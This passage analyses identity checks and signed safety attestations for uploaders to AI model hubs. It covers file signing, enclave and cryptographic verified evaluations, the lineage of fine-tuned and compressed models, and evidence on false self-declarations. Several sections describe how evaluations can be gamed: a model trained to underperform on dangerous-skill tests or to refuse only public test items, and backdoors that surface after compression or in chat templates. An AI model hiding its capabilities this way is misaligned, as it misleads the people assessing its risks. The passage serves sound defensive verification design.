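In this respect the downloader is the hub's equivalent of a cloud customer, and the uploader is more like a supplier. Identifying uploaders could still help a hub stop a banned one from returning under a new name, and it would give a court someone to hold responsible for a false statement. These are good reasons for a check, but the bureau gave different reasons for the cloud rule.

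The analogy works well when the uploader is the attacker, as with the fake OpenAI privacy tool. A verified name, if genuine, would have given investigators an obvious place to start. But nothing suggests that the fake tool was a capable model, so a duty limited to capable models would not have covered the case that cloud-style KYC fits best. The pseudonymous uploader of the GLM-5.3 derivatives is a harder case. That person advertised a model for offensive cyber use, which is more than innocent supply, but there is no public evidence that they attacked anyone.

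A hub could give a government firmer evidence that a capable model exists than a cloud provider could. A cloud provider may have to infer from patterns of use that a customer is training a dangerous model, and the 2024 draft would have required each provider to describe the tools it used to detect such training. A hub has the finished model, together with its name, its description and whatever the uploader says about its parent, and it can test the model if it is willing to pay.

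The distinction between foreign and American customers does not carry over well to a model hub. It made sense in presidential orders about foreign attackers, but a model with its safeguards removed is just as dangerous when its uploader is American. A hub that exempted Americans would also have to question every uploader to establish who was American, and would then leave many of them unverified.

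The ownership test might adapt to loose groups of pseudonymous contributors. Such a group has no shares, so nobody owns 25% of it. But the draft's definition of an "entity" includes a "group", and the person who manages the group's hub account would probably meet its test of substantial control. A hub could verify only that person, though they would then carry the risk for the whole group.

### Would the 2024 definition have reached hubs?

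On one reading, the 2024 proposal as written would have covered some hub services, but neither the bureau nor a court appears to have applied that reading to a hub.

The definition covers services that provide processing, storage, networks or other basic computing resources and let the customer "deploy and run software that is not predefined". It includes free and trial offerings.

Ordinary model hosting clearly meets the first part, since a hub stores the uploader's files. It probably fails the second, because the uploader does not run anything on the hub. Other people download the weights and run the model elsewhere.

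However, the bureau's explanatory notes state that the definition would also cover content delivery networks, which keep copies of files on servers around the world so that users can fetch them quickly. A hub that sends large model files to downloaders in many countries does a similar job. The notes exclude domain name registration because a registrar gives the customer no computing resources, but a hub does provide storage. A government lawyer could therefore argue that hosting alone is enough to meet the definition. The hub would probably have the stronger argument, based on the requirement that customers be able to run their own software.

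A hub that also lets users run their own programs or models on its machines would fit the definition much better. An objection that free users have no "account" looks weak, because the draft would have had little reason to mention free offerings if it excluded free users. The hub might base that objection on the draft's definition of an account as a "formal business relationship" in which someone records the details of transactions.

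If this reading is right, an American hub would have had to verify the foreign users of those features, but ModelScope, run by the Chinese company Alibaba, would not. The checks would also have applied to the wrong people. A student in Brazil who ran a small translation program on the hub's free machines would have had to prove their identity, while someone who only uploaded a capable model would not.

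The duty to report AI training has a similar gap. The draft defines training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power. Fine-tuning on the hub's machines would count if the model met the bureau's technical conditions. Merging and quantising would generally not count, because they usually involve no further learning. The hub also would not have had to report a model that someone trained on their own hardware and then uploaded, however capable it was.

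## What would an uploader certify, and how could anyone check it?

Under the 2024 cloud proposal, the US government would have learned who was training a large model, but not what the finished model could do. An uploader would have to attest to those capabilities. The attestation is worth collecting only if someone could later disprove a false one, which depends on its wording and on whether it identifies the exact files.

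CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry coalition on AI security, sorts signed claims about models into three main categories. Integrity claims identify the files, provenance claims describe how the model was made and from what, and property claims describe the model itself, including its evaluation results. A claim about safeguards is a property claim if it describes how the model behaves and a provenance claim if it describes how the model was trained. Intended use fits none of the categories well because it is a fact about the uploader, not the model.

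### Evaluations, safeguards and intended uses

All the wordings, tests and figures in this table are imaginary.

| Subject | Vague wording | Precise wording | What would show the precise wording false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | "We tested this model extensively for cyber risk." | "On 3 November we ran all 400 tasks of test suite X, version 2, on the files listed below, with the attached settings. The model solved 31. We made no other runs of this suite." | A repeat run with a clearly different score; records of another run |
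| Safeguards | "The model has strong protections against misuse." | "With the attached settings, the model refuses at least 940 of the 1,000 harmful requests in set Y. We have not tested whether further training removes this behaviour." | A repeat run with clearly fewer refusals; records of a test that the uploader left out |
| Intended uses | "For research purposes only." | "I am publishing this model for security tests on systems whose owners have agreed. I will not advertise it for any other use." | The uploader's own advertisements, messages or other model pages |

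The vague claim about evaluations is almost impossible to refute, because an uploader could call even a ten-question test extensive. The precise claim is about both the model and what the uploader did. Anyone who has the files, the tasks and enough computing power can check whether the model solves about 31 of them. A matching score would not show that the uploader ran the test, since they could have copied the number from someone else, but a hub mostly needs the number to be right. The claim "We made no other runs" is much harder to check, because disproving it would require the uploader's records, a cloud bill or a colleague willing to disclose other runs.

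Repeat runs rarely give exactly the same result. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, explains that rounding in a model's arithmetic depends on the software and on how many requests the computer processes together, and that one changed word in the output can alter everything after it. An honestly reported result of 31 could be 29 or 33 on another machine. The statement should give a margin of error, or the results of several runs, so that nobody mistakes ordinary variation for a lie.

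An uploader who makes a claim about safeguards also needs to state where the safeguard is. A company that sells access to a model can screen requests with a filter on its servers. People who download the weights don't get that filter, so a hub may learn nothing about the upload from a true claim about the company's online service. Even when a safeguard is in the weights, other people can remove it. To test this, a developer could retrain a copy on harmful examples for a fixed time and report how often it still refused harmful requests, though the result would apply only to that method of attack.

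Some claims about safeguards concern training. For instance, a developer might claim to have removed all working attack code from the training data. Nobody can confirm this by looking at the weights. If the model recites a supposedly removed passage, that is good evidence against the claim, but failing to find such a passage proves little. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for chips that could verify AI developers' claims, argues that a model's capabilities and safety are hard to establish from facts about its training, and that testing the finished model is more useful.

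An uploader's statement of intended use is a promise that inspecting the weights cannot confirm, because the weights contain no record of why anyone published them. A model that finds flaws in software does the same calculations whether a company is testing its own network or a criminal is probing someone else's. Inspection might raise suspicion, for example if a supposed translation model turned out to be very good at writing malware. But there could be an innocent explanation, since the uploader may have started from a base model that already had that skill.

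The precise wording in the table turns the intention into a promise about the uploader's own conduct, which other people can observe. If the pseudonymous uploader of the GLM-5.3 derivatives had made that promise, advertising a model for offensive use would have publicly broken it. The promise does not bind downloaders, so a stranger could use the model in an attack without making the uploader's statement false.

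### Tying a statement to exact files

An uploader could publish a careful statement about one model and then replace the files with another. To prevent this, the statement has to identify the files by their contents. Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, has a tool that does this for models. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool works.

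The tool computes a hash of each file, a short string that identifies the file's contents. Changing anything in the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. The tool then lists the hashes in a manifest. CoSAI recommends signing one manifest for the whole collection, because separate signatures on each file are harder to check and can become inconsistent.

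The manifest should cover more than the weights. Liu and Tsai (2026) note in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that attackers can leave the weights unchanged and hide harmful behaviour in the model's chat template, which formats conversations for the model.

To sign the manifest, the uploader logs in through an identity provider such as Google or Microsoft. The tool creates a new private key to sign this manifest and a matching public key that lets others check the signature. Sigstore then issues a certificate, typically valid for ten minutes, that links the public key to the uploader's account. Once the tool has signed the manifest, the private key is no longer needed, so the uploader has no long-term key to lose.

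Finally, the tool sends the signature and certificate to a public log and receives a proof that the log contains them. The log only accepts additions, so nobody can quietly remove or alter an entry. If a model were later used in an attack, its uploader could log a more cautious statement, but the original would still be there.

A downloader recomputes the hashes, compares them with the manifest, and checks that the signature comes from the account they expect. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the announcement of version 1.0 of the tool, suggests that hubs could run the same check and show the result on the model's page.

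The tool was built to protect files, but the same method would work for an attestation. CoSAI notes that the format can take additional fields, such as a model card. An uploader could therefore put the test results, safeguards and intended uses into the same signed document as the hashes.

Hashing and signing a model takes little time. Meiklejohn and colleagues hashed and signed the 30 gigabytes of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B in 1.5 seconds on a powerful server. The 2.3 terabytes of Llama-3.1-405B took 32 minutes, nearly all of it for hashing, with the signature adding about half a second.

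Few people sign models when signing is optional. Hugging Face lets uploaders sign their changes with keys they manage themselves, but Meiklejohn and colleagues cite studies that found such signatures on fewer than 2% of its models. The main site for sharing Python software dropped a similar option after few people used it and nobody could verify some of the signatures. By contrast, CoSAI reports that Nvidia has signed every model it has published in its own NGC catalogue since March 2025.

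A hub can also sign on the uploader's behalf. *Case Study* (2025), from the open-source security foundation OpenSSF, describes a prototype on Google's hub Kaggle that signs each model during upload, using the uploader's Kaggle account as the identity. OpenSSF considers it an advantage that most users never notice the signing. That is an advantage for protecting files, but an uploader who doesn't notice a signature hasn't vouched for anything, so a hub that wanted attestations would have to ask the uploader to read and confirm the claims separately.

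### What a signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with access to a particular account attached this statement to these files, but not that the statement is true. Meiklejohn and colleagues state that users cannot learn from a signature alone what a model does or how it was made.

It does not prove who uploaded the model either. Meiklejohn and colleagues mention that researchers once found 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens, strings that let a program act as an account holder. If a hub signed every upload automatically, a thief with such a token could probably sign as the account's owner. The hub could also sign as the owner, because it would confirm who had logged in. An owner who monitored the public log could at least discover the forgery.

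Signatures would not have stopped the fake OpenAI privacy tool either. The impostor could have signed the upload with a valid signature for their own account. Visitors would have been safe only if they knew which account was OpenAI's and checked the signature against it. Likewise, someone must establish which account is Meta's before signing can do what OpenSSF claims and end the guesswork about whether a model came from Meta or a spoofed account.

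CoSAI leaves users to judge a claim by how much they trust the account making it. If an account makes a false claim, they trust it less in future. This is sensible between companies that deal with each other for years, but much weaker against someone who can open another free account.

### Tests inside isolated hardware

The simplest way to check an open-weight model's score is to download the model and rerun the test. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) calls this trivial for evaluators with their own computers. A proof that the uploader ran the test is more useful when the checker cannot afford to run a large model, when the questions must stay secret from the uploader, or when a developer wants a result on record before releasing any files.

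One kind of proof relies on an enclave, also called a trusted execution environment. An enclave is a protected area of a computer that encrypts its memory, so that even the computer's owner cannot read or change what is running inside. The chip also signs a measurement of the software it has loaded, using a secret the manufacturer built into the chip. An outsider can check the signature to learn exactly which program ran.

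*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses an enclave to tie a test score to a model. The auditor sends the enclave the encrypted test program and questions, and the developer sends it the encrypted model. The enclave hashes all three, runs the test, and signs a record that links the hashes to the result. It then publishes the record in a public log. Nobody can later attach the score to a different model, because the hash would not match.

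Schnabl and colleagues' prototype was slow and expensive. It ran Llama-3.1-8B, compressed to 4 bits per weight, in an Amazon enclave that had to use ordinary processors instead of graphics chips (GPUs). It produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) per second, while the uncompressed model on a GPU without an enclave produced 202. The prototype's cost per 100,000 tokens was $5.80 instead of $0.12, mostly because of the ordinary processors, since the enclave itself only about doubled the cost. They expected a version on suitable GPUs to cost perhaps five times as much as unprotected computing.

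Trask and colleagues have since used such a GPU, an Nvidia H100, to test Google DeepMind's commercial model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite inside an enclave. The questions came from a reserve set of the safety benchmark AILuminate that no model had processed before. The evaluators never received the weights, and the design keeps the questions from Google. Trask and colleagues cite a 2023 Nvidia article for a computing overhead below 5% and do not report measuring it themselves. In their experience, legal agreements and code review are now a bigger obstacle than computing power.

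An enclave still requires trust, because its protection fails if the chip's manufacturer and the company running the computer work together, or if someone extracts the chip's secrets. In this pilot, Google owned the model, supplied the computer and ran the service that signed and verified the enclave's report. The evaluators could not inspect all the code, so they had to place a lot of trust in the company whose model they were testing. An uploader with no ties to the cloud company would be easier to trust, because the cloud company would have no obvious reason to help them cheat.

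The limit on model size is also easing. In 2025 Schnabl and colleagues noted that enclaves could not yet span several GPUs, which ruled out the largest models. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes newer hardware that also encrypts the links between GPUs, so one protected system can hold a model too big for a single chip.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

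A cryptographic proof can replace trust in a chip. Whoever runs the model also produces the proof, a file showing that a model with a certain hash turned a given input into a given output. Anyone can check it without repeating the calculation. If it is a zero-knowledge proof, checking it reveals nothing about the weights.

In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) applied this to whole evaluations. The developer runs the test as usual, then generates a proof for each answer and bundles the proofs with the model's hash and the final score. The method worked only for tiny models. For nanoGPT, a language model with 250,000 parameters, a single proof took 46 minutes and required a 219-gigabyte key. A language model needs a new proof for each token it generates, so proving one paragraph could have taken days.

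The methods have improved since. In November 2026 Solberg produced a proof for 4,096 tokens of text from Qwen2.5-32B, a model with about 130,000 times as many parameters, in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. Producing the proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the calculation and costs 6.4 cents. Checking it takes 19 seconds on one core of an ordinary processor.

Solberg's proofs are not zero-knowledge and would leak the weights over about 20,000 proofs. This doesn't matter for an open-weight model, but developers who want to keep their weights secret could use FlashProve, described in Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). Solberg says it can prove outputs from Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts its overhead at 70 to 95 times.

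Both systems produce proofs for a converted version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because the usual arithmetic is too unpredictable for an exact proof. For Qwen2.5-32B, the converted model's first choice of next token matched the original's 86.3% of the time. Solberg found that conversion lowered two other Qwen models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic by less than two percentage points, so the effect on a score may be small. But an uploader who relied on such a proof would be certifying a slightly different model from the one people download, and the statement should make that clear.

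These proofs are also much better suited to short questions than to realistic cyber evaluations, in which a model may run commands on a practice network for hours. Solberg's longest proof covers 16,384 tokens, and FlashProve works on stretches of 1,024. Neither proves what the practice network sent back to the model, and those responses largely determine whether an attack succeeds.

An open hub that already has a model's weights would do better to rerun a test than to rely on proofs of the results, even when the questions are short. At Solberg's prices, proving 1,000 answers of 4,096 tokens each would cost about $64 and take one GPU about 26 hours. Rerunning the same questions without proofs should cost about $1.50, if cost is proportional to computing time. Proofs are more valuable for closed models, because outsiders have no weights to run.

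Claims about training need different proofs. *VeriLoRA* (2025) covers LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training only a small set of extra weights. Proving the steps of this training took between 122 and 249 seconds for models of up to 13 billion parameters, and checking took less than four seconds. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proofs of training for models of 0.125 to 13 billion parameters. Such proofs could show that a developer used the declared data and method, but not that the resulting model refuses harmful requests, which is what a hub most needs to know.

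### How a proven score can mislead

South and colleagues concede that an attestation is only as useful as the evaluation behind it. A model can get a perfect, proven score on an easy test.

Scores also depend on how the tester prompts the model. Schnabl and colleagues measured 58.9% for the uncompressed Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, without showing it any worked examples. They compare this with a published score of 66.7% for Llama with five examples before each question, and attribute the difference to the prompts. Developers normally want high scores, so they have good reason to find the most effective prompts. An uploader who has to report how dangerous a model is has the opposite incentive. They could run the test in an enclave with weaker prompts and obtain valid proof of a score that is too low.

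An uploader could also mislead by reporting results selectively. Trask and colleagues cite research showing that one leading AI company privately tested 27 versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, and published only the best. An uploader could do the reverse with a cyber test by running it ten times and publishing the lowest score. The proof would be valid for that run but wouldn't show that the other nine had taken place.

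An uploader who knows the questions in advance can also cheat. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training data of about half of the 31 models it examined. Such leaks usually inflate scores for ability. To inflate a score for safeguards, an uploader could train the model to refuse the 1,000 requests in a public test but leave it willing to answer almost anything else. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* warns that developers could similarly train a model to do badly on particular tests of dangerous skills, and therefore recommends keeping the questions secret.

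A hub could deal with most of this by choosing the test, the settings and the number of runs itself, and by drawing the questions from a secret set after the uploader had signed the manifest. The uploader then couldn't pick a weaker method or train on the specific questions. Someone would still have to write good secret questions and replace any that leaked. And a model trained to hide a skill in general, instead of on particular questions, might still go undetected.

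### A model that changes hands twice

Suppose a company publishes a base model with a signed statement like the ones in the table. The company adds that it removed attack code from the training data and intends the model for office work. Marta fine-tunes the model on Portuguese medical questions and uploads the result. Jun then compresses Marta's version to run on a laptop and uploads that.

| The company's claim | For Marta's model | For Jun's model |
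|---|---|---|
| These are the exact files | Fails, because the weights have changed | Fails again |
| Solved 31 of 400 cyber tasks | Unknown until someone tests her files | Unknown until someone tests his file |
| Refuses at least 940 of 1,000 harmful requests | Unknown; fine-tuning may have weakened it | Unknown |
| The company removed attack code from the training data | Still true of the company's training; Marta has to answer for her own data | Still true of the company's training; Jun has to answer for any data he used |
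| The company intends the model for office work | Still true of the company; Marta has her own purpose | Still true of the company; Jun has his own purpose |

Claims about the past still apply after each step, since nothing Marta does can change what the company removed from its training data, but claims about behaviour no longer apply because they describe different files from the ones Marta and Jun are publishing. CoSAI therefore wants a new signature after any fine-tuning or compression. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) also points out that each change to a model requires hashing and signing it again, and that everyone involved needs to be able to make their own attestation.

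Marta can honestly sign that she started from the company's files, giving the hash of their manifest. She can describe her data and method, report the results of any tests she ran on her own version, and state her purpose. She can't present the company's refusal rate as her version's. If she used LoRA, she might publish only her small file of extra weights. The company's signature would still be valid for its own unchanged files, and a careless visitor might think it covered the combined model.

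Marta could also lie about where her model came from, for instance by naming a parent with a better safety record. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes a zero-knowledge proof that a fine-tuned model came from a particular public model through a declared method and dataset. Marta would have to cooperate, because only she has the training data. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) instead tests whether one model descends from another by comparing how knowledge changes between them. It notes that false claims of descent are more common among open-weight models.

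Jun has slightly changed the model's behaviour too. In the experiments by Schnabl and colleagues, the compressed Llama model scored 51.4% on MMLU and the uncompressed one scored 58.9%, although the two runs also differed in how much text the model could take in at once. The rate of toxic answers hardly changed. Marta's scores are therefore a reasonable guess at Jun's, but he cannot certify his own without running the tests.

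The uploader can certify that he compressed Marta's model faithfully. His signature alone would not prove it because, as Liu and Tsai point out, a dishonest uploader can also validly sign a file with a hidden backdoor. To check his claim, someone would need to compress Marta's model again in the same way and compare the hashes of the two files.

At present, people rarely publish enough information to make this possible. Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded repositories of GGUF files, a popular format for compressed models, on Hugging Face in August 2026. None of the 198 with usable files recorded everything a checker would need. All of them lacked details of the software environment, such as the compiler and its settings, which can change how numbers round and therefore the finished file.

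The gap looks easy to close for new models. Liu and Tsai tried to recreate eight compressed files from four repositories that had published most of their ingredients. They succeeded with seven on one common type of processor after supplying two missing details, a compiler setting and the exact level of compression for each part of the model. They could not recreate an older file. They also could not recreate one publisher's calibration data, which guides the compression, from the same source text, so whoever compresses a model has to publish that data too.

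Jun's statement should therefore give the hashes of Marta's files, the calibration data and his own result, along with his exact settings and software, so that anyone could repeat his work. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, an internet draft (Sharif, 2026), would have Jun report how far each layer of the compressed model differs from the original, and let others reject the model if the differences were too large. This is a weaker check, since Liu and Tsai made a model choose a different next word with a change too small for their statistical tests to detect. Comparing hashes would have revealed it.

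Jun's model could be unsafe even if the recreated file matched his exactly. Liu and Tsai describe attacks in which someone prepares a model that behaves well until another person compresses it. Marta could do this, pass every test on her own files, and leave Jun to publish the harmful version in good faith. His record would still be accurate, and only a test of the compressed file itself could reveal the problem.

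By the end, each of the three should have signed a statement about their own work. For now, only someone who has tested Jun's file could honestly sign a claim about how the model behaves. That person doesn't have to be Jun, because CoSAI's approach lets other people add their own signed claims to a model. If nobody has tested the file, the entry should be "not tested".

That entry would be common, even on the files that matter most in practice, since Liu and Tsai note that people who run models on their own machines typically use compressed versions. A hub that required a test result from uploaders like Jun would probably receive a lot of copied scores. It would learn more by accepting "not tested" from Jun and running its own test on any capable derivative before making it public. The test could start with a short set of secret questions that costs a few dollars to run.

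## How often are self-declarations false, and what does a false one cost?

Researchers have often counted the blanks in Hugging Face's model cards, but they have rarely checked whether the completed parts are true. A hub can eliminate blanks by refusing to publish a capable model until its uploader completes the form, but this won't prevent false answers, and it gives an uploader who has run no tests a reason to make up results. No study appears to have measured how often safety claims on a model hub are false. The best figures on false declarations come from US defence contracting.

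### Blanks in model cards

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found model cards for 67% of models on Hugging Face, and half of those cards had fewer than about 240 words. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 159,000 models in which uploaders disclosed the training data for 14%, reported anything about bias for 18% and specified a licence for 32%.

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable inventory of what went into a model. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) reports an average completeness score of 54 out of 100 for 97,940 such inventories, which software had generated from Hugging Face's model pages. Model-card documentation scored lowest, at under 20%.

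*Learning From the Best* (2026) cites a study that rated the documentation of the 1,000 most-downloaded models above that of the bottom 1,000. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models as of January 2026. All but two had a card, 85% had an explicit licence and 75% had safety-specific fields, but only 21% referred to an acceptable use policy. Within this group, models with more downloads did not have fuller documentation. The developer mattered more, with cards from Meta and Google using more safety terms than those for Alibaba's Qwen models.

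These figures measure whether a statement is present. Chae and colleagues searched the cards for words from a list of risk categories, so a card that said "we have not tested this model for cyber risk" would presumably have matched. They also found that many safety sections contain only general warnings, such as that the model may produce harmful content, and don't say what was tested or when the safeguards fail. Such a warning can hardly be false, so it would be useless as an attestation.

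Uploaders disclose technical details more often than unsuitable uses. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) scored 100 model cards from Hugging Face. Over 90% covered the model's architecture and evaluation metrics, but only about 60% mentioned uses for which the model was unsuitable. A mandatory form with fixed questions should help most with disclosure of unsuitable uses.

### False or doubtful entries on Hugging Face

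Some declarations of a base model are obviously wrong. Stalnaker, in *An Analysis of the Machine Learning Supply Chain on Hugging Face*, collected data on 760,460 models in July 2024 and found 675 that uploaders had listed as their own base model. Another 2,501 declarations named a base model that Stalnaker couldn't trace, perhaps because someone had deleted or renamed it or the uploader had mistyped its name. In 16,477 cases the uploader gave a base model's name without its owner, which may not identify the model. For example, 39 other models share the name of the popular "roberta-base".

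Most of this looks like carelessness. It would still matter for attestations, because a statement about a derivative's origin is useless if nobody can tell which parent it refers to. But a hub could easily prevent much of it by checking each entry against its own list of models during upload.

Licences provide the closest thing to a large test of whether declarations on a hub are reliable. MIT, Apache and similar licences let anyone reuse a work if copies keep the licence text and the copyright notice. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) checked for both in 4,077 models labelled with such a licence. Only 4.2% included the full licence text, and 3.2% included both the text and a notice. Of 16,408 GitHub applications with the same kinds of licence, 74% had both. The rates probably differ because GitHub users expect to see a licence file,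 while Hugging Face users pick a licence as a label on the model card.

Verified accounts did no better. Among the 15 verified Hugging Face organisations with the most followers in the sample, 7 of 462 models and datasets met both conditions. Hugging Face knows who these organisations are, and many of them employ lawyers. They probably do want others to reuse their work, as their labels say, but they left out the documents that would make the permission dependable.

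In *Don't Trust the Label* (2026), Jewitt, Li and other members of the same team traced licences along 232,270 chains, each running from a training dataset to a model and then to an application that uses the model. In 62% of the chains, at least one item had no declared licence. Of the 87,639 chains with a recognisable licence at every step, 37.5% lost or replaced at least one type of licence along the way. Permissive terms usually lasted to the end, but fewer than 7% of the chains that started with any stricter type of licence kept it.

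The law on whether a dataset's licence binds a model trained on it is unsettled, so a changed label may be lawful and isn't necessarily a lie. The sample also covers only popular models whose uploaders declared their training data. Uploaders have done so for 7.1% of the models on Hugging Face.

In a clearer case from the study, a dataset called Books3 circulated under an MIT license label although it contained 196,640 books from a pirate library. The rights holders had given no permission, so the label was false. Developers trained models on the data for years before a Danish rights group forced its withdrawal in 2023.

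The licence studies are a better guide to statements of intended use than to test results. The licence for StarCoder, a code-writing model, forbids certain uses. Of 321 applications that used StarCoder and declared a licence of their own, 314 dropped those terms. An earlier audit, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), found that 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application removed restrictive clauses. An original developer's statement that a model is only for defensive security work would probably disappear from derivatives in the same way, unless the hub automatically copied it onto their pages. The hub could do that only for derivatives whose uploaders name the parent model.

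### Defence contractors' security scores

American companies that handle sensitive but unclassified military information must meet 110 security requirements. Each company scores itself on a scale from −203 to 110 and reports the result to the Pentagon. This resembles an uploader's attestation because the company doing the scoring has the most to gain from a good score. It is also one of the few self-reporting systems in which a government has later inspected some of the companies.

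The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2019) reported deficiencies at all nine companies that its auditors assessed from a sample not chosen to be statistically representative. The auditors also found that the offices awarding the contracts had no process for verifying that contractors met the requirements.

According to the compliance firm Etactics, Nick DelRosso, an official at the Pentagon's assessment centre, reported in September 2022 that 16 contractors had given themselves an average score of 56, while government reviewers had given the same companies an average of −58. The sample is small, and Etactics does not explain how the centre chose it. The reviewers also worked from each company's written security plan, so a company with good security and a poor plan would have scored badly. Even so, a gap of 114 points is too large for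 poor plans alone to explain.

The most useful finding for model hubs is that the prospect of inspection seems to have made many contractors correct their own declarations before any inspector had visited. After the Pentagon announced in March 2022 that it would begin reviewing self-assessments, more than 150 companies' scores fell by over 100 points, and one went from the best possible score to the worst. DelRosso said that some scores had also risen substantially but did not say how many, so the overall change is unknown.

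The contractors may have misunderstood the requirements rather than lied, which was one explanation the centre considered. Specialists made similar mistakes. Pivot Point Security (2022) relays a Pentagon official's account that, when companies that were to assess other contractors were themselves checked, 70% of those claiming more than 100 points could not support the claim.

Other cases are harder to excuse as mistakes. The contractor LOGZONE declared a perfect score of 110, according to the security vendor Kiteworks. Government assessors gave it −170, according to another vendor, TrustedSec. LOGZONE settled a federal case over the score in June 2026. TrustedSec also lists a university research body whose score was for a fictitious computer environment that held none of the information in question.

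The Pentagon created a certification programme in 2020 to check contractors' compliance, relying largely on private assessors. The DoD Inspector General (2025) found that the department had no process to ensure that all of these assessors were qualified. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, warned that there might be too few of them. In July 2026 the administration suspended the programme's next phase, which would have expanded independent assessments. A hub that sent capable models to outside testers would need to find enough testers and make sure they were qualified.

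Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (2026) describes a survey of 302 contractors, published by the compliance vendor CyberSheath. The average self-reported score rose from 33 in 2025 to 51, a five-year high, while the share of contractors who were very or extremely confident that their score was accurate fell from 89% to 65%. The survey took place in May, before the suspension, so the suspension can't explain either change.

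These percentages should not be applied to uploaders. Deliberate lies could be more common on a hub, because a pseudonymous uploader may not have a legal name, an office or contracts to lose, as a contractor does. But an uploader reporting one test on one set of files has far fewer chances to make an honest mistake than a contractor judging 110 requirements across a whole company's computers. The effect of expecting a check seems more likely to apply to uploaders than any particular error rate.

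### The secure-software form

The US government also told agencies to have their software vendors attest that they followed certain practices for writing secure software. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the policy dates from September 2022, and the White House approved a common form in March 2024.

No one has published an error rate for these attestations. In an order signed in January 2025 (Federal Register, 2025), President Biden criticized some vendors for promising to follow security practices and then leaving well-known flaws unfixed. Their attestations weren't necessarily false, since a company can follow the listed practices when it writes a program and neglect the program later. An uploader could likewise report accurately how they trained a model that turns out to be unsafe.

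Biden's order would have produced better evidence by having vendors send their attestations and supporting records to the government's cybersecurity agency for checking. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that an official would have published the results and could have referred failed attestations to the attorney general. President Trump cancelled these plans in June 2025 but kept the basic attestation form. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Trump 47's First Cybersecurity Executive Order* describes the cancelled checks as a response to perceived weaknesses in self-attestation.

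The government stopped requiring the form on 23 January 2026. In the memorandum *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, the president's budget director called the process "unproven and burdensome" and argued that it put compliance ahead of real investment in security (Vought, 2026). He also objected that it discouraged agencies from setting requirements to suit their own risks and ignored insecure hardware. The memorandum contains no claim that vendors made false statements. Agencies may still ask for the form.

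Steve Lipner, who heads the software industry group SAFECode, disputed the complaint that the requirement was a burden. He wrote that companies with mature security programmes almost certainly followed the practices already and only had to say so. He also noted that one form served the whole government, whereas vendors may now have to answer different questions for each agency. His first point may not hold for a small company without such a programme, but the second is a good argument for hubs to agree on one form.

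This case is evidence about policy design more than about honesty. The government dropped its plan to check the attestations, so supporters of the form had no results to counter the label "unproven". A hub that collected uploaders' statements for several years without checking any would have the same problem.

### When does a false statement pay?

Suppose an uploader knows that a statement is false and cares only about money. Making it pays if the gain is greater than the expected penalty:

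gain > chance of detection × chance of tracing the author × penalty

An uploader might gain from a false declaration by saving the cost of the skipped tests, or by attracting extra users with a good safety score. All the figures below are invented.

| | Traceable uploader | Untraceable uploader |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from the false statement | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Chance that someone detects it | 20% | 20% |
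| Chance of tracing the author after detection | 80% | 2% |
| Penalty if traced | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Expected penalty | $3,200 | $80 |
| Average result of lying | Loses $1,200 | Gains $1,920 |

A larger penalty does little to deter the untraceable uploader. It would have to reach $500,000 to make lying unprofitable, and a hobbyist could not pay that much. Better detection after publication isn't enough either, because the expected penalty would be only $400 even if the hub discovered every false statement.

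Knowing who made a statement also achieves little if nobody checks it. If the chance of detection were 5% instead of 20%, the traceable uploader's expected penalty would fall to $800 and lying would again be profitable. The Pentagon knew who all the defence contractors were, for example, but many of them lowered their scores only after it announced reviews.

The formula leaves out losses that a hub can impose without tracing the uploader, such as closing the account. If an established pseudonymous account were worth $15,000 to its owner in reputation and paid work, a 20% chance of losing it would cost $3,000 on average, which is more than the $2,000 gain. A new, free account is worth almost nothing, so the threat of closing it would do little to deter anyone.

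The table assumes that the uploader collects the gain before anyone detects the lie. Suppose the hub tests the model before making it public and catches 90% of false statements. The untraceable uploader then gets the $2,000 only one time in ten, so the expected gain is $200. The expected penalty is 90% of 2% of $20,000, or $360, so lying loses money on average. Someone with no chance of being traced would still come out slightly ahead and could try again from another account. The hub could make retrying harder by recognising files it had already rejected, which would force the uploader to alter the model each time.

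The chance of detection also depends on the type of claim. A hub could rerun short tests that need little compute and catch most false scores on them, but it would rarely discover selective reporting unless it controlled the tests itself.

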